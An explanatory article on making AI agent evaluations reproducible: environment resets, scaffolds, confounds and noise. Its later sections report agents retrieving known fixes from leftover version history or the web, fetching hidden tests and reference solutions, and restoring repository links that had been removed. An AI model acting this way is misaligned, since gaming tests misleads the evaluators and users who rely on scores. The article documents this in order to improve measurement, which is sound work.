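# Reproducible evaluation of AI agents: clean starting states, fixed conditions and standardised scaffolds

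## What an agent evaluation measures and what can distort it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by opening web pages, running commands or editing files. An agent evaluation gives the agent a set of tasks and grades the results. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, public leaderboards use them to rank models, and companies consult them before buying. Besides the model, a score depends on the software around it, the state of the websites and files at the start, the computer, the grading method and luck, though readers usually attribute it to the model alone. Reproducible evaluation means controlling and recording these other influences so that people can work out why two scores differ.

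### One task from start to grade

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can shop online. The task is to order one blue phone case from a test shop and have it sent to the customer's office. Before the agent starts, a program launches a copy of the shop, loads its database with a known catalogue and no orders, opens a browser and logs in as the test customer. This program, the *evaluation harness*, also starts the agent, records what happens and grades the attempt. The *environment* is everything the agent can observe or change. Here it includes the browser, the shop's pages, the database behind them and anything else the agent can reach over the network. The environment's *state* is its contents at a given moment, including anything left over from an earlier attempt, such as a phone case in the basket.

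An agent consists of a *model* and a *scaffold*. The model only turns an input into an output. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) points out that by itself the model remembers nothing from one call to the next and cannot act. The scaffold supplies the memory and the ability to act. It sends the model the instructions, a description of the current page and a list of permitted actions. The model returns an action, such as a click on the search box. The scaffold carries out the click, adds the new page to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the agent reaches a limit on steps or time.

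The *grader*, which can be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. For the phone case, a short program could search the shop's database for an order with the right item and address. The agent's closing message is poor evidence of success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives the example of a flight booking, where the agent may say it has booked the flight but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, applies the same kind of check to orders, because a confirmation page can appear even when no order was placed.

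An *episode* is one attempt at one task, from the starting state to the grade. Its *trajectory* is the full record of the model's outputs, tool calls and the environment's responses. A *run* consists of one episode for each task in a benchmark, and its score is the share of episodes that succeed. This score estimates pass@1, the probability that the agent solves a task in one attempt, averaged over tasks.

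Terminology varies between texts. Anthropic calls an episode a trial and treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that the literature uses "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" for the same software. When a paper reports a change of "harness", it is worth checking whether the agent or the testing equipment changed.

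### Why agent tests have more sources of variation

A fixed question-and-answer test is much simpler. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, four possible answers to each, and a template that instructs the model to answer. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, the evaluator mainly chooses the template's wording and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. When Epoch AI varied these for one open model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeating an unchanged set-up produced a spread of about the same size.

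An agent's actions affect what it faces next, whereas the questions in a fixed test stay the same whatever the model answered before. In an online shopping task, clicking the wrong colour at the third step changes the page on which the fourth step starts, and two episodes that start identically may have little in common by the tenth step. Changes can also outlast the episode. Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history that earlier attempts had left in a code repository. For this reason, El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, count the initial state of the environment, including files and caches, as part of the agent's input.

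Evaluation code can substantially change a model's score, even on a simple test such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's public leaderboard noticed that LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta, scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the evaluation code. The same weights scored 63.7 under HELM, Stanford's evaluation software, and 48.8 under the evaluation harness of the research lab EleutherAI. The original MMLU code from Berkeley gave 63.6 in Hugging Face's table.

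All three implementations used the same questions. The Berkeley code compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. HELM let the model generate text and marked it wrong if it produced anything other than the correct letter. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both letter and text. The prompts also differed slightly. These differences affected models differently. Under EleutherAI's code, GPT-NeoX-20B, a much weaker model, scored higher (33.3) than under Berkeley's (26.2), and Falcon-40B overtook LLaMA-65B. EleutherAI later changed its software to match the original method. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes a later case in which Google's Gemini paper reported 71.8% and outside researchers obtained 65.22%. It lists undisclosed prompts among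 the reasons such scores were hard to reproduce.

Concerns about reproducibility arose earlier in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) showed that random seeds and implementation details could make algorithms hard to compare. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) brought a similar criticism to language-model agents, objecting to rankings that ignored cost and to evaluation practices too unstandardised to reproduce. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement from the US standards institute NIST, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

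### Confounds, noise and bias

Suppose an evaluator tests model A in the phone-case shop on Monday and model B on Tuesday, without reloading the database. Model A's orders have used up the stock of blue cases, so model B fails more often and looks like the worse model. The missing stock is a *confound* because it differs between the compared conditions and affects the score, so its effect can be mistaken for a difference between models. A slow shop server that delays both models equally may lower both scores, but it is not a confound in this comparison.

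A *control* is a step taken to deal with a confound. The evaluator can hold the stock constant by reloading the database before every episode. If that is impossible, the evaluator can alternate the two models to balance the effect between them. Failing that, the evaluator can record the stock before each episode to estimate how much it affected the results. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives a typical list of what to hold fixed: model and system versions, tools, permissions, resource limits, containers and the reset state.

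Some of the variation in scores is random noise and some is systematic bias, and they call for different treatment. Write the score of run *r* as

*Y*ᵣ = *μ* + *b* + *e*ᵣ

where *μ* is the value the evaluator is after, *b* is a bias that is the same in every run, and *e*ᵣ is noise that averages zero and has a standard deviation of *σ*. Over *n* independent runs, the noise in the average shrinks to *σ*/√*n*. The bias stays where it was. With *σ* at 2 points and *b* at 5, sixteen runs reduce the noise to half a point and leave the average five points off.

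*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found substantial noise in agent tests, with single-run scores varying by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The clearest side-by-side measurement of noise and bias comes from a test of chatbot answers. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by a model, and held the prompts and answers fixed. Rerunning the grader unchanged moved the total score by about a point, while having it return only a label lowered the total by 4.09 points. More reruns would make each total more precise but would not remove the difference between them.

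The square-root rule also applies only when the episodes are independent. According to Anthropic's guide, if twenty episodes fail because the same machine ran short of memory, they are not twenty separate pieces of evidence about the agent.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

People use "reproducible" in at least three senses. In the weakest, the same team can *repeat* a run with the same set-up and get about the same score. The score can change even when every setting is fixed. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, notes that a model's outputs can vary at temperature zero, for reasons such as how the provider batches requests.

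*New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from ACM, the main professional society for computing, defines the other two terms. Another team has *reproduced* a result when it obtains the measurement with the same set-up, using the original authors' code and data. It has *replicated* the result when it obtains the measurement with a different set-up that it developed independently. ACM used the two words the other way round until 2020, so older papers may use them in the opposite sense.

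In the shop example, a second laboratory reproduces the score by downloading the shop, the scaffold and the grader and getting roughly the same percentage. A third laboratory tries to replicate the conclusion, for instance that model A orders more reliably than model B, by building its own shop and scaffold. It shouldn't expect the same percentage, since its tasks may be easier. A failure to reproduce the score suggests that something in the original conditions went unrecorded. If the conclusion doesn't replicate, that may mean only that it holds in fewer settings than the first laboratory thought.

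A score can pass the first two tests and still be wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes a case on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests by changing a database. The benchmark's grading function works out what the database should contain at the end by resetting it and running the reference solution in it, then leaves the result there. The benchmark's own software uses the function's verdict and never reads the database again, so its scores are unaffected. Chen's evaluation harness graded each episode separately after the session had ended, so it read the reference solution's work instead of the agent's. It recorded 4,194 database passes in 4,320 episodes. When Chen replayed the recorded actions in a clean database, the number fell to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Another team running the same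 code would have reproduced the error, which added between 24 and 34 points depending on the agent, enough to change which one came first.

The same thing can happen when nothing is broken. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of a flight-booking task and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the evaluation as written counted this as a failure. The International Network's guide uses the term *construct validity* for whether an evaluation measures the concept it is meant to measure. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) states a further condition for agents, that a score is evidence about the model only if the model makes the decisions on which success depends. If the scaffold in the phone-case task contained a ready-made checkout script, the agent might score 100% every time, and the evaluator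 would learn very little about the model.

### Claims about a model and claims about an agent

For a given set of tasks, the score is a function of several things at once:

*Y* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *E*₀, *C*, *G*, *ε*)

Here *M* is the model, *S* the scaffold, *E*₀ the starting state, *C* the machine with its time and resource limits, *G* the grader and *ε* chance. Specifying *M* takes more than naming the weights. Hardy and colleagues treat the same weights at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. Epoch AI found that scores for the same open model differed between hosting providers, some of which cut responses short.

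An evaluation that supports a claim about the model compares *f* for two values of *M* with everything else equal. If the claim is about the whole agent, *S* can change along with *M*, because the scaffold is part of what the user gets.

| Component | Claim about the model | Claim about the whole agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Varies | Varies, together with its scaffold |
| Scaffold | The same for every model, or several scaffolds with every model in each | Part of the agent; record the version |
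| Starting state | Fixed | Fixed |
| Machine and limits | Fixed | Fixed, unless the machine comes with the product |
| Grader | Fixed | Fixed |
| Chance | Average over repeated runs | Average over repeated runs |

The table lists no exceptions for the grader. The International Network's guide covers simpler automated tests but describes many of its practices as applicable to agents. It calls for the same scoring criteria in every comparison but allows more variation in how the outputs are produced. An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do may have good reason to give each model the prompt that suits it.

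Published papers often omit details of the evaluation that can affect the score. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on question-and-answer or coding benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight identified the exact software image of its environment. The sample is small, and a single auditor did the scoring.

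Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the score as a function of model and scaffold and stress that a fixed scaffold ranks models only under that scaffold. For example, model A might score 60 and model B 55 with one scaffold, but A might score 50 and B 58 with another. Both comparisons would be fair and repeatable, but they would rank the models in opposite orders. Statisticians call this an interaction. It matters in practice because changing the scaffold has moved individual models' scores by tens of points on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

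Hardy and colleagues put a size on the difference between the two claims. Their reliability coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. For complete agents it lay between 0.935 and 0.994, depending on the benchmark. For the underlying models it lay between 0.148 and 0.841. With *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the coefficient for models is

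*σ*²(model) / [*σ*²(model) + *σ*²(model × task)/*t* + *σ*²(model × scaffold)/*s* + *σ*²(residual)/(*t s*)]

Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but not the third, which reflects how differently the models respond to different scaffolds. With the few scaffolds in the data, the team estimated that even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the coefficient by at most 0.097. An evaluator who wants to rank models and has tried only one or two scaffolds should probably add another scaffold before adding more tasks.

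## Resetting the browser and the website between episodes

Adding scaffolds or tasks improves a comparison only if every episode begins in the state the evaluator intended. This is difficult with browser tasks because websites store much of what visitors do. *WebHarbor* (2026) is a collection of 153 imitation websites for testing and training browser agents. Of its 3,518 tasks, 35.6% change data that the site stores, such as an order, a booking or an account setting. Unless the evaluation harness undoes these changes, the next episode starts with them.

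### Where state survives

An earlier episode can leave traces in the browser, on the website's server and in the agent. Each needs its own reset.

| Place | What can survive | What a reset does | What the reset misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Cookies, local storage, cached pages, open tabs, logins | Opens a fresh profile with none of these | Everything on the website's server |
| Website's server | Baskets, orders, posts, settings and other database rows | Replaces the site's data with a saved copy | The browser, the agent and any outside service the site has contacted |
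| Agent | Conversation, notes and other memory, configuration files | Starts the agent with an empty conversation and new configuration files | Memory that a provider keeps under the user's account |

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser to recognise it on the next visit. Local storage holds larger items, such as a half-completed form. Both belong to the browser profile, so a fresh profile removes them, along with old tabs and logins, but it does not undo changes on the server.

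Suppose an episode in the phone-case shop ends with a case still in the basket. If the agent shopped as a guest, the shop found the basket through a cookie, so a fresh browser profile starts with an empty basket. But if the agent had logged in, the basket is stored in the shop's database under the customer's name, and the case is still there when the evaluation harness opens a fresh browser and logs in as the same test customer. The next agent adds a case, checks out and orders two. The grader checks for an order of one, so it fails an agent that followed its instructions.

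Anything left in the agent from an earlier task is harder to notice, because neither the browser nor the website shows it. In *AgentTell*, a study of privacy, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly an earlier task can influence a later one through the conversation alone. An agent read a private fact about its user on one site, such as trade union membership, and then registered the user for an event on a second site. The user had told it not to pass on personal details. It could register through the union or choose a general option that revealed nothing.

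Every session began with a fresh browser profile, and the second site was the same whether or not the agent had done the first task. Across 20 scenarios and six models, agents that went straight to the second site chose the general option in 87.2% of sessions, compared with 31.2% for agents that had done the first task. The team deliberately kept the conversation from the first task, but an evaluation harness that failed to clear it could produce a similar difference, and checking the cookies or the database would not reveal the cause.

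Coding agents have the same problem in a different place. Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds from Anthropic and OpenAI, keep settings and past conversations in files outside the repository on which the agent is working. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParanoiaEval*, a test of whether coding agents take unnecessary precautions, gave each of 9,600 episodes a separate configuration directory as well as a fresh container, which is an isolated copy of the software and files that the episode needs. They also removed files from the test repositories that give instructions to particular coding assistants. Such files are not leftovers, but one that only some of the compared agents read would be a confound. (Leftover files can also contain answers, which is a separate problem.)

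### The reset procedure

WebArena's shop, shop administration panel, discussion forum and code-hosting site are working applications, each with its own database, and they run in containers. A container starts from an image, a fixed file with the software and the original data. A separate layer on top stores the agent's changes. To restore a site, the evaluator stops the container, deletes it along with that layer and starts a new one from the same image. Restarting the old container leaves the changes in place, and so does deleting it if the database is in a storage volume outside the container.

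BrowserGym, a common interface to several web benchmarks, automates this step with a routine called prepare_backend. Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*. The routine checks the site's address and login details, then performs whatever reset the benchmark needs. For WebArena it restores the containers, so if one agent has rewritten the test user's biography, the next agent finds the original text. This reset prepares the site for each new agent rather than each new task. At the start of each task, a separate setup function takes a blank page, usually logs in, creates any data the task needs and opens the first page, but it does not restore the rest of the site.

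On a desktop an agent can change any file or program, so the evaluator has to restore the whole computer. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, uses virtual machines, which are simulated computers whose disks the evaluator can save as snapshots. Before each task the evaluation harness returns the machine to a snapshot and then runs the task's setup steps, such as copying in a spreadsheet and opening it. The browser profile is on the same disk, so restoring the snapshot resets it too. The scaffold usually runs on another computer, so the evaluator has to reset its conversation separately. Restoring a snapshot also doesn't undo what the agent did through outside services, such as sending an email.

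For a browser task on a site that the evaluator hosts, a workable sequence is:

1. Let the grader finish, save the trajectory and the final state, and close the old browser and agent.
2. Restore the website's server and wait until it returns a normal page.
3. Start the agent with an empty conversation and a new configuration directory.
4. Open a fresh browser profile, log in if the task requires it, and add the task's own data.
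5. Compare the result with the intended starting state, record the outcome and hand control to the agent.

The order of grading, restoring and logging in matters. Restoring the server before the grader has finished would erase the evidence it needs. A login made before the restore can also stop working, because many sites store valid logins in the database, and the restored copy does not include the new one.

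### Checking that the reset worked

A reset script can finish without an error message and still leave old data behind. The most direct test is to plant some data before the first real run and check whether the reset removes it. The evaluator can put an odd item in the basket, post a forum message containing an unusual word, set a cookie and write a line in the agent's memory file. All four should be gone after the reset, and any that remain show which part of it failed.

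A reset that works on the first day may fail later, for instance when the disk fills up, so a quick check before every episode is useful. When the site is new, the evaluator records the number of rows in the tables for orders, posts and users, or computes a checksum of their contents. The evaluation harness repeats the count or checksum after each reset and stops if the result differs. The checksum has to leave out fields that change by themselves, such as the time of the last login, or every check will fail.

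The grader can also help check the starting state. When Luo and colleagues built their benchmark, they ran each task's grader on the untouched repository and again after applying a reference solution. They accepted a task only if the grader's check failed the first time and passed the second. (They exempted 28 read-only tasks from the first condition because the correct outcome for those tasks was an unchanged repository.) The first check would also suit routine use after a reset. If the grader detects an order for a blue phone case before the agent has done anything, the shop is not clean. The second check belongs in the preparation of the benchmark because applying the reference solution changes the state.

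AgentLab, BrowserGym's companion software for running experiments, can also replay an old episode. Its ReproducibilityAgent repeats the recorded actions on the same task and shows how the new prompts differ from the original ones. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues recommend looking at the first few steps, before the two episodes diverge. They built the tool to detect changes in benchmarks over time, but it would also reveal a leftover item in the basket.

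### Starting logged in or logged out

When a task requires an account, the evaluator has to decide whether the agent starts logged in. BrowserGym's setup function typically logs in before the agent takes over, and REAL, a benchmark with copies of 11 real websites, also starts with the user logged in. In *WebHarbor*, where about a third of the tasks require an account, the agent has to log in itself.

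Automatic login affects scores. *WebHarbor* tested four small models on 226 WebArena tasks, first with automatic login and then with the user name and password in the task description. Without automatic login, the models' overall success rates fell by 1.8 to 4.9 points. The ranking stayed the same, but the best model's lead over the second grew from 2.7 to 4.9 points. Results on individual sites changed more. Without automatic login, the best model completed one of the 26 forum tasks, down from seven, but its success rate on the code-hosting site rose from 25.0% to 30.4%. With so few tasks per site, some of this may be noise.

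An evaluator can start agents logged in to measure how well they do the task itself, such as editing an order, or logged out to measure the whole job, including finding the login page and typing the password correctly. Either choice is defensible if all agents start the same way and the evaluator reports which it was.

Starting states that vary by accident cause trouble. Many evaluation harnesses log in by loading saved cookies, which can expire halfway through a run. An agent that should have started logged in then faces a login page with no password, and the failure looks like the agent's fault. Logging in again before each episode avoids this, and the check in step 5 can confirm that the first page shows the customer's name.

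### Agents that share a site

Even a perfect reset before each episode does not help if another agent is using the site at the same time. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *WEBSERV*, point to an earlier training set-up in which several agents shared one server, so one agent could find an item in the basket that another had added. In an evaluation, such a collision depends on timing, so it may happen in one run and not in the next, and the evaluator may attribute the difference to the model's randomness.

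Agents with their own customer accounts have separate baskets, but they still share the stock, the forum threads and the shop-wide settings that an administrator's task might change. The dependable solution is to run a separate copy of the site for every episode in progress.

An evaluator with only one copy of the website has to limit which tasks run at the same time. BrowserGym's data for WebArena includes a graph of which tasks must come before others, and AgentLab can follow it when scheduling a run. According to Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, this limits WebArena to two to four tasks at a time, whereas a laptop could otherwise handle up to 20. When a study compares several agents, AgentLab runs them one after another and resets the site in between.

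### How one task changes the score on another

Resetting the browser and website between agents keeps agent B from starting in the state agent A left behind, but A's early tasks can still affect its later ones. The size of this effect depends on how good the agent is.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the evaluator resets the site only before the run. The first 20 tasks write to the site, and each completed write makes a different one of the 80 later tasks impossible. An agent with a true success rate of 80% completes 16 writes, which leaves 64 later tasks usable. It solves 80% of those, or 51.2 on average, for a score of 67.2. An agent with a true success rate of 60% completes 12 writes and solves 40.8 of the 68 usable tasks, for a score of 52.8. Without resets between tasks, the measured gap between the agents shrinks from 20 points to 14.4.

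Both agents did the same tasks in the same order, and both began with a clean site. The stronger agent still lost more, because it completed more of the writes that did the damage. For *N* tasks, of which *w* write to the site and come first, an agent with success rate *p* has an expected score of

*wp* + (*N* − *w* − *wp*)*p* = *Np* − *wp*²

The loss is *wp*², or 12.8 points for the stronger agent and 7.2 for the weaker one. Giving both agents the same task order does not change this difference.

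If each write spoiled four later tasks instead of one, the stronger agent would score 28.8 and the weaker one 31.2, reversing their ranking. If each write spoiled only one task and the writing tasks came last, neither agent would lose any points. If the tasks were shuffled instead, each write would have a 50% chance of coming before the task it could spoil, so the expected scores would be 73.6 for the stronger agent and 56.4 for the weaker one.

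The changes that real episodes leave behind are less regular. Some make later tasks easier. For example, a task to subscribe to a forum passes at once if an earlier episode has already done it. Failed episodes also leave changes, such as an order for the wrong item. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score afterwards with a formula like this one. BrowserGym's dependency graph avoids the conflicts that its developers know about, but an agent that makes a mistake can change pages that no task was meant to change.

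### Resetting per episode or per round

Resetting before every episode removes the effect of task order. Many evaluators reset less often, usually once per pass through the tasks. In *Environment Maps*, for example, Feng, Sharma and Maamari (2026) fully reset WebArena's containers before each 812-task evaluation run.

Their agents succeeded on 14.2% to 28.2% of the tasks, and at such rates this schedule probably does little harm. In the example above, an agent with a 28.2% success rate would lose only 1.6 points. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% of the test tasks in *WebHarbor* when it worked through the browser, and an agent at that level would lose 15 points in the same example.

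The argument for resetting less often is that each reset takes time and computing resources. Lu and colleagues found that a new copy of WebArena's shop took 8.96 seconds to start and 6.78 GiB of disk space with Docker, the usual container software, compared with 1.78 seconds and 28 MiB with their own system, WebServ. Memory use was about the same, at 1.63 GiB for Docker and 1.74 GiB for WebServ.

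Much of the difference in disk space comes from a single file of several gigabytes, which the shop alters every time it starts. Docker copies the whole file when any part of it changes, whereas WebServ uses a file system that copies only the altered blocks. Running two hundred shops at once would need about 1.3 TiB of disk space with Docker and 5.5 GiB with WebServ. WebServ can also copy a running site, so that several agents can continue from the same point in a task.

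If each of WebArena's 812 tasks needed one such launch, the launches would add two hours to a run with Docker and 24 minutes with WebServ. These estimates are based on launches on a large server that had already started the shop twice, so the files were in its memory. Lu and colleagues give a start-up time of about a minute for an ordinary WebArena installation, which would add more than 13 hours. The sites in *WebHarbor* keep their data in small database files, and a reset took 6.68 seconds on average, including the overhead of the platform running them.

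Episodes take much longer than this. *WebCoach* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 460 seconds per task for one of its browser agents. A nine-second reset would add 2% to an episode of that length, and a one-minute reset would add 13%. Reset time is therefore a weak reason to skip resets in an evaluation, though it matters more in training, where developers may need thousands of copies of a site at once. An evaluator who is short of time can run the database check after every episode and restore the site only when the check finds a change. This adds almost no time to read-only tasks, and unexpected writes still trigger a reset.

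### Restarting after a browser error

Some episodes break off because a connection drops or a page never loads. In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's small browser agent of that name on live websites. If an error in the environment prevented an episode from finishing, they restarted it up to five times, each time in a fresh browser session with nothing left from the earlier attempt. They never repeated an episode in which the agent had stopped with a wrong result or used up its steps, which would have given agents extra chances at tasks they had failed. They applied the same rule to every model.

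A fresh session resets the browser, but the interrupted attempt may already have changed data on the server. Suppose the connection drops after the agent orders the phone case but before the confirmation page appears. The second attempt starts in a clean browser, the agent orders another case, and the grader finds two orders. On a live website, the evaluator cannot remove the first one. The risk was smaller for Fara-7B because Microsoft had trained it to stop before purchases and other steps that are hard to reverse, but the agents it was compared with did not have this training.

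On a site that the evaluator hosts, every restart, including an automatic one, should go through the whole reset procedure. AgentLab relaunches tasks up to three times if they fail because of system errors. A task relaunched after the others have finished starts on a site they have already changed, unless the site is reset first.

### Agents that are supposed to remember

People who use agents seldom give them a clean start. A personal assistant stays logged in, keeps notes about its owner's habits and works in accounts full of old orders and messages. An evaluation that erases all this arguably tests agents under conditions that few users will encounter. It may also rank agents wrongly if some use their memory better than others.

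This is a good reason to test agents with memory, but it doesn't justify letting data left over from earlier episodes accumulate. A known starting state can include history. The evaluator can fill the test account with two years of orders, give the agent a file of notes about the customer, save all of it and restore it before every episode. The reset then removes only the history that would otherwise differ between agents by accident.

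Studies of agents that learn from experience have to let memory carry over between episodes, because that memory is what they are testing. *One Rollout Is All You Get* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested SOLO, a method in which an agent adjusts a small set of additional weights after episodes that a judging model rates as useful. Every run used the same sequence of 324 episodes, made up of 108 WebArena tasks repeated over three rounds, with a different fixed order in each round. The additional weights and a short list of recent episodes carried over from task to task. The websites returned to their original state at the start of each round. In a parallel test on mobile apps, the phones were reset before every task.

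The team also ran the same agent without learning on the identical sequence of tasks. With Qwen3-VL-8B, success on WebArena averaged 20.1% without learning and 24.9% with it, over three runs each. With UI-TARS-7B, most of the gain appeared in the second and third rounds, when the agent met the same tasks again. Without the resets between rounds, an agent could have passed a repeated task because its own earlier post was still on the forum, and this would have looked like learning. The websites kept their changes within a round, so task order may have affected the results, though probably only slightly at these success rates.

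Liu and colleagues gave their browser agents a store of summaries of past episodes, from which a second model drew advice. They compared agents with no store, with a frozen store of GPT-4o's episodes, and with a store that grew from the agent's own episodes. For their largest agent, the success rates were 47.3%, 57.4% and 61.4%. The smallest agent did slightly worse with either store than with none. During each task, the system left out all earlier episodes of that task so the agent could not look up its previous solution. The tests used live websites, which the team could not reset.

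The frozen and growing stores differed both in whose episodes they contained and in whether they grew, so either difference could explain the four-point gap between them. The order of the tasks was not fully fixed either. Several browsers ran in parallel, and each began a new task when it became free, so the contents of the growing store at the start of a task could depend on how quickly other episodes had finished.

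Feng and colleagues avoided this by keeping the memory constant. They used 179 recordings of people working on WebArena to build a map of each website, showing its pages, possible actions and common procedures. The success rate was 14.2% without recordings or maps, 23.3% with the raw recordings and 28.2% with both. Their system can also update a map from the agent's own episodes, but they switched that off for the experiment, so the maps stayed the same from the first task to the last.

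Freezing an agent's memory is the simplest way to measure how useful that memory is. To measure how well the agent builds a memory, the evaluator has to let the memory grow and treat the whole sequence of tasks as a single unit. Each repetition then starts with the original memory and restored websites, and uses the same tasks in the same order.

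## Checking what the agent can find or reach

Restoring a saved copy before every episode makes all episodes start alike, but the copy may contain the answer. Suppose the evaluator of the phone-case shop tests the grader by placing the correct order by hand, forgets to delete it, and then saves the database as the master copy. From then on, every agent that opens the customer's order history sees the right case and the office address. The task is then much easier than the evaluator thinks, and a checksum won't detect the mistake if it is based on that same copy.

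An agent may find an answer that an earlier episode or the environment's builders left behind, or it may find one on the internet. A reset removes only what earlier episodes left. It restores any answer that is in the saved copy of the environment, and it doesn't affect the internet.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST calls all these cases *solution contamination*, meaning that the agent solves the task with information that the evaluator did not mean to provide and that would be missing in the real situation. CAISI distinguishes this from training data contamination, in which the model already saw the benchmark during training, so cleaning the environment does not remove it.

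An agent that looks up an answer may not have broken any stated rule. In the background section of its study of cheating in evaluations, CAISI therefore considers only whether the solution went against the evaluator's intent, because that is what matters for the measurement. It doesn't consider whether the model knew it was doing something wrong.

### Answers from earlier attempts

Anthropic reported in January 2026 that leftover version history had helped Claude on some of the company's internal tasks. A code repository normally keeps this history in a hidden folder, where each saved change, called a commit, stays readable even after the visible files have gone back to an older version. If an evaluation harness restores the files but keeps the folder, an agent may be able to read a previous agent's solution.

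Anthropic gives no figure for the size of the advantage. If an evaluator tests model A and then model B on the same repository, B can also read the history that A left, so the order of testing confounds the comparison. Starting each episode in a new container from a clean image removes the history left by earlier episodes.

### Later fixes in the SWE-bench repositories

Starting SWE-bench tasks in a new container did not keep the answers from the agent, because the container image included some of the fixes. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the agent a real bug report and the project's code from before the developers fixed the bug, and hidden tests check whether the agent's change works. The code files were the correct earlier versions, but the version history of some repositories also contained later commits, including fixes for the bugs in question.

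In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench tasks that people had checked were solvable, noticed agents reading these later commits. The maintainers' code for removing the commits had missed some. They later removed the remaining history from the benchmark's images and did more cleaning in early 2026, according to *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's article for Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents.

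The maintainers said that only recent models had used the loophole, and only in a small fraction of episodes. Nobody had then searched all the existing trajectories, but CAISI's logs from 498 tasks are consistent with the maintainers' claim. Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at later commits, though never at the fix for its own task. OpenAI's o3 solved two tasks after looking up newer code online. CAISI warns that its detection tool may have missed cases.

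Agents can also find answers outside the version history. CAISI found that agents had discovered the solution to a task in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, accidentally left in a configuration file. In about a third of the successful fixes by SWE-agent with GPT-4, an early leader on SWE-bench, the bug report or its comments already contained the solution. Cleaning the repository would not fix those tasks, so the evaluator has to rewrite or drop them.

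Sometimes an agent can learn from its environment only that an answer exists. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, which was newer than the fix. It concluded that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

Evaluators have cleaned the version history in two ways. Cursor deletes all of it, starts a new history with a single commit, and restores the original only for grading. The software company Superconductor keeps the history up to the task's starting point and removes everything later, including commits that no longer belong to any branch. Superconductor's method takes more care, but it leaves the agent the old commits, which developers use because they often explain why a piece of code looks as it does.

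Neither method is enough if the agent can download the history again. While training Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model from Alibaba, the developers removed the repositories' links to GitHub, along with branches and tags. Later in training, agents tried to restore the links or fetch a new copy.

### Cursor's comparison

Cursor measured how often agents retrieved known fixes and how far scores fell when it made retrieval harder. For the first measurement, an auditing agent read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting (Opus 4.8 Max) on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark built from real repositories, and judged whether Opus had worked out the fix or retrieved it. The auditor saw the problem and the full trajectory, but not whether the episode had passed.

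By its count, 63% of the successful episodes had retrieved the fix. In 57% of the trajectories, Opus had found the published change or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it had taken the fix from the version history. A few cases across Cursor's tests were more direct. One agent found a copy of a SWE-bench page that showed the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another obtained the hidden test files and wrote the expected error message into its code.

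Cursor then reran the tests in a stricter environment. It replaced the version history with a single commit, as described above, and blocked the network by default. A proxy, a program that all traffic has to pass through, let the agent install software packages from approved registries and blocked all other traffic.

On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score changed by less than a point.

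Cursor also tested 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. These four show how unevenly the stricter environment affected them:

| Model and effort | Open environment | Strict environment | Fall in points | Rank, open → strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 | 1 → 1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 | 9 → 18 |
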